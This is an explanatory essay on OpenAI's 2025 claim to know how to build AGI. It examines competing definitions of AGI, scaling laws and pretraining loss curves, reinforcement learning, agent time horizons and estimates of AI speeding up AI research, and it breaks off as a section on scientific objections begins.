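# AI developers' claims to know how to build AGI, and the case for releasing AI in steps

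## The 2025 claim and what its words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Several companies have made it their goal. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, describes its mission as making sure that AGI benefits everyone. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In the same passage he defended the company's practice of releasing AI to the public in steps, usually called iterative deployment. A developer releases increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to prepare the next. The claim about building AGI is technical, while the case for releasing AI in steps is about policy, and a person may accept either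 without the other.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

Altman wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He claimed to know the method, but did not write that the company had built AGI or give a year. Two weeks later, when rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, he told people to calm down, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (2025).

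"Know how to build" could mean that a developer has a complete method and needs only money, computer chips and time. It could also mean, more weakly, that the developer has a promising research programme and expects to solve the remaining problems, but could be wrong about one of them. Altman did not specify which he meant, but elsewhere in the post he wrote that AI development had taken many twists and turns and that he expected more, which fits the weaker meaning better.

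In the next sentence, Altman forecasts that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. TIME magazine's account of the post described agents that might act for days at a time. This is the only sentence in the passage that gives a year, so it is the easiest to check afterwards, although Altman says only that the change "may" happen. The forecast is also related to the sentence about AGI, because OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI is based on autonomy and paid work, and an agent in the workforce would involve some of both.

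Altman then wrote that putting tools in people's hands step by step leads to "great, broadly-distributed outcomes". A paragraph earlier, he had defended the same practice on safety grounds, because gradual release lets the developer learn from experience and gives society time to adapt. So he expects one practice to make systems safer, give society time and spread the benefits, but a release schedule that is good for one of these purposes could be bad for another. OpenAI also defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people, while Altman's sentence about outcomes describes tools that people use. Experience with such tools may not carry over to systems that work without anyone operating them.

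Finally, Altman announced that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive work. He expects it to speed up scientific discovery well past what people could manage alone. TIME noted that OpenAI had earlier insisted its mission was AGI, not superintelligence. The month before the announcement, Altman had said that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long continuation from there to superintelligence. That view helps explain the change in aim. If he saw AGI as an early stage in a long development, his confidence about reaching it is a more modest claim than it sounds.

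Near the top of the same post, Altman wrote that there is "still so much we don't know", which is consistent with his confidence later in the post. Brewers made reliable beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast existed. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position, because they design a training process that produces abilities nobody wrote in by hand. But developers can know how to build a system this way without knowing how to control it, and TIME recalled that OpenAI had previously written that it did not know how to steer superhuman AI reliably.

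### The technical vocabulary

The kind of AI model discussed here is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of its training. The model goes through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers call the average error on unseen text the model's log-perplexity, and they use formulas called scaling laws to relate it to computing power, data and model size.

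Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. A grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models trained this way on hard problems learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These are called reasoning models, and they generally do better with more test-time compute, the engineers' term for the computing time spent on each question. Altman had them in mind when he opened *Reflections* by announcing a new paradigm.

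An agent is roughly a reasoning model running in a loop. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it a goal, carries out the actions it requests (such as running a program or opening a page), returns the results and repeats the process. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looks back on his March 2025 argument that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding would all keep driving progress. Those four are a fair guess at what "how to build AGI" meant to someone at OpenAI that winter.

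Deployment means putting a system to use. Usually the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, alter the model or withdraw it. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run the model and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer can also deploy a model internally, for its own research and coding, before any public release or without one, and it can release a single model in stages. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying customers some days later, and kept its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

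### Knowing the route, naming a date, announcing arrival

Saying that one knows how to build AGI, that it will arrive by a certain year, and that it already exists are different claims, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others. Altman made the first claim. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, made the second when he said that AI systems could outsmart humans by 2026, as TIME reported. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the third. He told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models because one could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He considers how well they did those things a separate matter, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the early language models were general despite being clumsy.

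A developer can know how to build AGI and still miss the predicted date because chips, electricity or money run short, while a forecaster can get the date right by extending a trend without knowing which method will work. A dated forecast is proved wrong if the date passes without AGI, and a claim that AGI has arrived is proved wrong if someone finds an ability that the system ought to have and lacks. The claim to know how to build AGI is much harder to disprove. It would be false if AGI turned out to need an idea that OpenAI did not have in January 2025, but a company that adopts the missing idea two years later can always describe it as a refinement of its existing work.

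OpenAI has since gone from claiming to know how to build AGI to something close to claiming that it has built it. When the company launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, connected the announcement to the company's old definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. Brockman was vaguer. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that the term has become marketing. That may be too harsh on Brockman, but if AGI is a spiritual concept, nobody can test whether OpenAI has reached it.

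Even within Google, people disagree about whether AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas says it arrived some years ago. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, expects it in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Both men can look at the same models, and most of their disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

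### What counts as AGI

Altman did not specify which definition he meant, as Wiggers pointed out in *OpenAI is turning its attention to 'superintelligence'* (2025). Wiggers reasonably guessed that he meant the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires deciding what its terms mean. "Most" could refer to tasks, working hours or wages. The charter does not limit economically valuable work to work at a computer, so the phrase includes nursing, plumbing and driving, and a system without a body might fail to qualify however clever it was. "Outperform" means the system must do better than the people who now do the work, not just match them.

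OpenAI has also defined AGI in other ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on OpenAI's website, describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that mentions neither autonomy nor the economy. The company's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, reportedly tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits and left the final declaration to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board, according to TIME. A system could pass the profit test because it was sold well, or fail it because it was expensive to run. Brockman said that by the time of the Astra launch, the term no longer triggered anything in the contract.

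In July 2024 OpenAI introduced a scale of five levels. In order, they are chatbots, reasoners (which solve problems about as well as a highly educated person), agents, innovators (which help with invention) and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. AGI appears nowhere on the scale, and Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024) asked where it was. Altman answered in a Bloomberg interview in January 2025 that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that one could find people who would call each of the five levels AGI (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). He hoped the levels would replace the yes-or-no question with a more specific account of progress. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with *Reflections*, which appeared the same month. If he thinks the word can refer to five quite different things, he cannot mean very much by saying he knows how to build AGI.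 He seems to use the phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" to avoid this difficulty. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis away from AGI, which takes up less room in the principles that Altman published in the spring of 2026 than it did in the charter (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026).

The term AGI is older than these companies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition from work on international security. Under that definition, AGI rivals the human brain and is usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of the earlier use.

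Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to make the term measurable by rating a system on both how well it performs and how general it is. They judge what the system can do and ignore how it works inside. They also ignore whether anyone has put it to use, because legal, ethical or safety concerns can keep a capable system off the market, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, explains. The performance levels, as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, begin at Emerging, which is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert the 90th and Virtuoso the 99th. Superhuman means better than everyone. The scheme therefore has five grades of AGI, and the ChatGPT of the time already belonged to the lowest. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later objected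 that Morris and colleagues still treated generality as all or nothing, and proposed five grades of generality too.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses plain "AGI" to mean the Competent grade, which it describes as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. That description leaves out that the grade refers to the median *skilled* adult. The two standards can differ greatly. In calculus, for example, the median skilled adult is far ahead of the median adult, who cannot do any. The paper sets the bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

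Legg, who co-wrote that paper, also speaks of "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. An agent can meet this standard without being brilliant at anything, but not if it fails at something ordinary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, proposes a way to measure something close to this. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the share of people each system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median on even one to struggle with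 some real-world tasks.

Hassabis sets a higher standard, which is the full range of human cognition, including its peaks. His "Einstein test" is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human would pass. So two co-founders of the same laboratory use the same term for the abilities of a typical person and for those of Einstein.

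*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and borrows its tests from psychology. It covers ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of ability testing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are measuring human-level AI, not predicting automation, so a system could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and fail their test, or the reverse.

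The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares two forecasts from the same year. The investor Nathan Benaich, in the *State of AI Report 2026*, predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, estimated when a system would beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. Their median answer was 2050. Some of that gap must be real disagreement about the speed of progress, but without Benaich's definition it is impossible to tell how much.

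### One system under each definition

An AI system could be strong at research mathematics and coding but unreliable at simple visual tasks, such as counting the objects in a photograph or reading a dial. Real models have come close to this. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI feats includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but four out of ten for visual processing.

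| Definition | Does the system meet it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended ability through language | Yes, as did much weaker models | Only generality counts |
| Genewein and colleagues: median human level on most cognitive tasks | Arguably | "Most" leaves room for a weak spot, though they judge current models "not yet general enough" |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | Unsettled | How much paid work needs eyes or hands |
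| OpenAI's five levels | It reaches the agent level, perhaps the innovator level | AGI has no place on the scale |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | No | Typical people find the visual tasks easy |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median on all ten faculties | No | Perception falls below the median |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult | No | Four out of ten for vision and full marks elsewhere make 94% |
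| Hassabis: the full human range | No | The visual gap is enough; the Einstein test would need a model that has never read about relativity |

Most of the disagreement in the table is about whether a system must do *most* things or *everything* at a human level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, reaches the same conclusion about the systems of 2025: they fail the standard of the well-educated adult because their abilities are uneven, however high the best of them are. One good reason for a strict test is that ordinary jobs mix abilities. An analyst who writes superb code but misreads every third chart will need someone to check the work. However, few people would pass the strict test. If the ten faculties were independent, about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all of them. They are correlated, so the true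 share is higher, but it is surely a minority.

Tools complicate the verdict further. A model that cannot read a dial may be able to call a separate program that can. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this approach has a drawback, since a person does not obviously become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. With a good enough vision program, the system in the table might pass several of the tests it now fails, without any change to the model itself.

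How much OpenAI had to know for Altman's claim to be true depends on the definition of AGI. Under the charter, OpenAI only had to know how to build a system that outperforms humans at most paid work, which might not require closing the visual gap. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it had to know how to build a system with all ten abilities. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mathematics rose from four marks to ten and on-the-spot reasoning from zero to seven, but the ability to store new long-term memories was still at zero in 2025.

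## The technical argument that the route to AGI is known

Altman gave no technical argument for his claim in *Reflections*. Later writing from OpenAI supplies most of one, and it has five steps:

1. A model that gets better at predicting text gets more capable in general.
2. More computing power, more data and better algorithms reliably improve prediction.
3. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning turn what the model has learned into correct answers to hard problems.
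4. Agent software applies that ability to long tasks.
5. AI research consists of long tasks too, so AI can take it over and find whatever is still missing.

Because of the last step, OpenAI could claim to know the route without knowing every component of an AGI. It would only need to know how to build a system that could discover the rest. Altman came close to saying this in *The Gentle Singularity*, a post from later in 2025. He wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that existing tools would help people find new insights and build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the loop in which AI improves AI.

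If each of the five steps had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five were right would be only 59%. Someone could therefore think every step likely but the conclusion only slightly more likely than not. The true odds may be higher, because one step can partly compensate if another fails. For example, if pretraining stalled, reinforcement learning could sustain progress for a while.

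### From predicting text to general ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued for the first step in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He grants that from afar modern AI looks like a collection of techniques, each aimed at a particular ability. But he thinks these techniques are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a compression program gives short codes to likely continuations and long codes to unlikely ones, so better predictions make smaller files.

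To predict text well, a model must learn far more than grammar. The training text includes proofs, bug reports followed by their fixes, and laboratory results followed by interpretations. Once a model has learned the style of such passages, it can reduce its error further only by getting better at working out what has to come next.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to measure this. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. It does the same for every token in the test text, and the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity. A probability of one half gives a value of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Raschka finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity tracks real-world performance, even though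 it doesn't measure success at any task.

A model's individual abilities are much harder to forecast than its average error. Bradley, Biderman, Koyejo and their co-authors (2024) studied why, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. To score such a test, a researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the right and wrong answers, picks the most probable answer, and counts how often it is right. Each step weakens the statistical relationship between the score and the scale of training.

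The average also doesn't show which tokens a model predicts well. Most tokens in a computer program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, and the few that determine whether the program works barely affect the average. Two models with the same log-perplexity can therefore differ in what they can do. A premise of the argument is that as models run out of easy gains, further improvement comes increasingly from the tokens that matter. This is plausible, but log-perplexity alone cannot confirm it.

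### What scaling laws promise

Developers expect prediction to keep improving because of scaling laws. The simplest form of such a law is

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

L is the log-perplexity, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. L0 is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which of two synonyms a writer will choose. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible error, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

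Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Another factor of ten takes 11% off what is left, so a hundredfold increase cuts the reducible error by about 21%. To halve that error, a developer needs 2^20 times the computing power, or roughly a million times as much.

Progress of this kind is dependable but very expensive. The web essay *llm progress* quotes Altman, who wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". When b is small, the formula above is close to a logarithm over a few factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in resources gives roughly the same improvement.

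The formula goes back to 2020, when a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found an exponent, b, of about 0.05 for computing power. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla learned from more than four times as much text as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and beat it using the same amount of computing. DeepMind's fit included a floor, L0, that OpenAI's had lacked, and implies a b of about 0.15. At that value, ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the reducible error. The 11% therefore illustrates how the formula works and shouldn't be read as the improvement to expect from a training run in 2026.

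These laws are patterns in data, and no theory guarantees that they will continue. They also describe what happens when a developer scales up a fixed recipe, but developers keep changing the recipe. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve"), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have accounted for most of the recent gains. This weakens the word "reliably" in the second step, because a developer can use a scaling law to predict the effect of ten times the computing power, but not when somebody will think of a better algorithm.

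### The curve OpenAI published

Developers usually keep their pretraining results secret. Pachocki published OpenAI's to give developers a common measure on which to base shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks OpenAI could conceivably see another large set of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that he expects AI itself to contribute to them.

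The table adds more exact values from 机器之心. It also converts each log-perplexity into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token. The last column is a capability score from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability score |
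|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | – |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | – |

From GPT-3.5 to Astra, the typical probability rose by only ten percentage points, while the models went from writing passable emails to proving theorems. If three more points bring another change of that size, Pachocki's window is momentous. But he specifies a level of error, not the abilities that would come with it. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities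 would appear at which point on this scale. The first step of the argument gives reason to expect that a model at 0.70 will be more capable, but not that it will have any particular ability that AGI requires.

### Two slopes and two forecasts

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, excluding the unreleased model, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

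A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new rate. Counting from November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in the summer of 2029 or in the spring of 2027. Reaching 0.68 would take about three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

In January 2026, OpenAI's models stood at about 0.9, and extending the old line would have put them at 0.76 in roughly six years. They reached it before the end of the year. Extending the steep line could mislead in the same way, since it rests on less than a year of data, and METR later estimated the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The old rate of 0.022 is itself an average of uneven progress. Much of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, there was then little change until GPT-5.2, almost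 three years later.

Whether the steep line continues depends on what caused it. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation that fits the public record. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas and put idle computing power to use. A developer can clear a backlog only once, so the line should flatten again. If the line is steep because AI has begun to speed up research, it could stay steep or get steeper.

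Computing power alone gives no firm forecast either, because nobody knows the floor, L0. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure. With b at 0.05, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five times the computing power if the floor is zero, but about 190 times if it is 0.5.

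There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov gives evidence against this last objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and his main result hardly changed.

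Anthropic's figures offer a rough check. The company uses its own data, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. 机器之心 gives 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The figure fell by about 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.031 a year in the second, so the curve bends much less than OpenAI's. METR also finds Anthropic's speed-up less clear, partly because the company's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This comparison favours gw's explanation, since a company with no backlog would have less catching up to do.

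### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but their capability scores range from 127 to 149. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 heavily with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and log-perplexity does not reflect that training. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

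Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, concludes that pretraining loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but does not capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's description of loss as a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. The gains from reinforcement learning weaken the claim that all ability comes from prediction, but they also give developers a second way to improve models when progress from pretraining is slow, as they did for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

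Ivanov estimated how much the second way contributes. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained base. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole. So roughly half the pace (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) did not depend on better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, progress would continue without better pretraining, but more slowly.

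Oddly, the speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining in early 2026 has no matching break in either ECI or METR's own capability index, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) (roughly, "METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how much they gain from using extra output tokens to think longer. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they relied on this ability and how much on prediction. If gains from longer thinking kept scores rising while prediction stood still, the later jump in prediction need not produce a visible break.

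Reinforcement learning requires a model that already succeeds occasionally, because training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Someone must also be able to grade the attempts, which is easy for code and mathematics but hard for deciding which line of research to pursue. Measured progress is consistent with these requirements. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits.

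The best-known charts give only limited evidence of how efficiently longer reasoning works. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against computing time on a logarithmic axis and got a steadily rising line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force, such as making many attempts and keeping the best, can produce a similar line on such a chart. It suggests that o1 probably does better than brute force, but the chart cannot show by how much.

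The gains may also have come unusually fast for a reason that will not recur. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay on METR's measurements, argues that developers at first used little computing power for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so they could multiply it quickly. Once the two use about the same amount, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. In that case, the fast gains would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year, and the older, slower pace would then return.

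### Longer tasks

METR tests whether agents can turn this ability into work by comparing them with people. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes when AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, came out in January. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and few employers would accept a model that fails half the time.

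METR at first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised figures of early 2026, the horizons of models from 2024 onwards doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, horizons would grow eightfold in a year, from Opus 4.5's figure to about 39 hours, a full working week.

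That number is an extrapolation. METR acknowledges in the full title of its November 2026 update that direct measurement has become difficult. For that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Calibrating a test with month-long tasks requires someone to spend a month on each task, and few organisations can pay for many of those. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

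The fourth step assumes that tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result represent long work in general. Much of a month-long job is finding out what the client really wants, noticing that the plan has gone wrong, and dealing with colleagues. A model could have a horizon of several weeks on METR's tasks and a much shorter one in a typical office.

### AI that does AI research

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on AI's role in AI research. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so its AI was in effect judging its own share of the work.

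*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. As with perplexity, the result depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1% and 26% passes 90% near the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points passes it in early 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tenth of the work may be much harder than the first.

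The share of work that Claude leads also differs from the gain in research speed. If the 26% that Claude led had taken no time, and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that capabilities at the company are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. If that is right, Claude must also be helping a great deal with work that people still lead.

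The finding surprised Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress for a living. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They all now think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, some company will probably have AI systems in 2027 that it would choose over the best team of human researchers.

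Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a late-2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposes an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that does not involve AI systems doing research. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents with that. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps the same improvement from reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give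 its estimate more weight, but the public figures fit either account.

Even if AI is already speeding up research, the gains may not build on themselves. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks the evidence for the first stage has become much stronger. The second stage also depends on computing power, because researchers need chips to run experiments, and extra labour may not help much if they have to wait for them. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed rules out the more extreme versions of this worry, but that a shortage of chips could still slow progress later.

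Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers with reinforcement learning alone. If so, the uncertainty about the next 0.06 of log-perplexity matters less than it seems, and the argument depends mostly on whether AI can do the parts of research that nobody knows how to grade. Newsroom America reports that METR tested models on two tasks of that kind in its November update. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI ability for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

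## Scientific objections to the claim

In a survey conducted in the months around Altman's post, 76% of the 475 AI researchers who responded said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About two thirds of the respondents were from universities. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the results in March 2025 in the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research.

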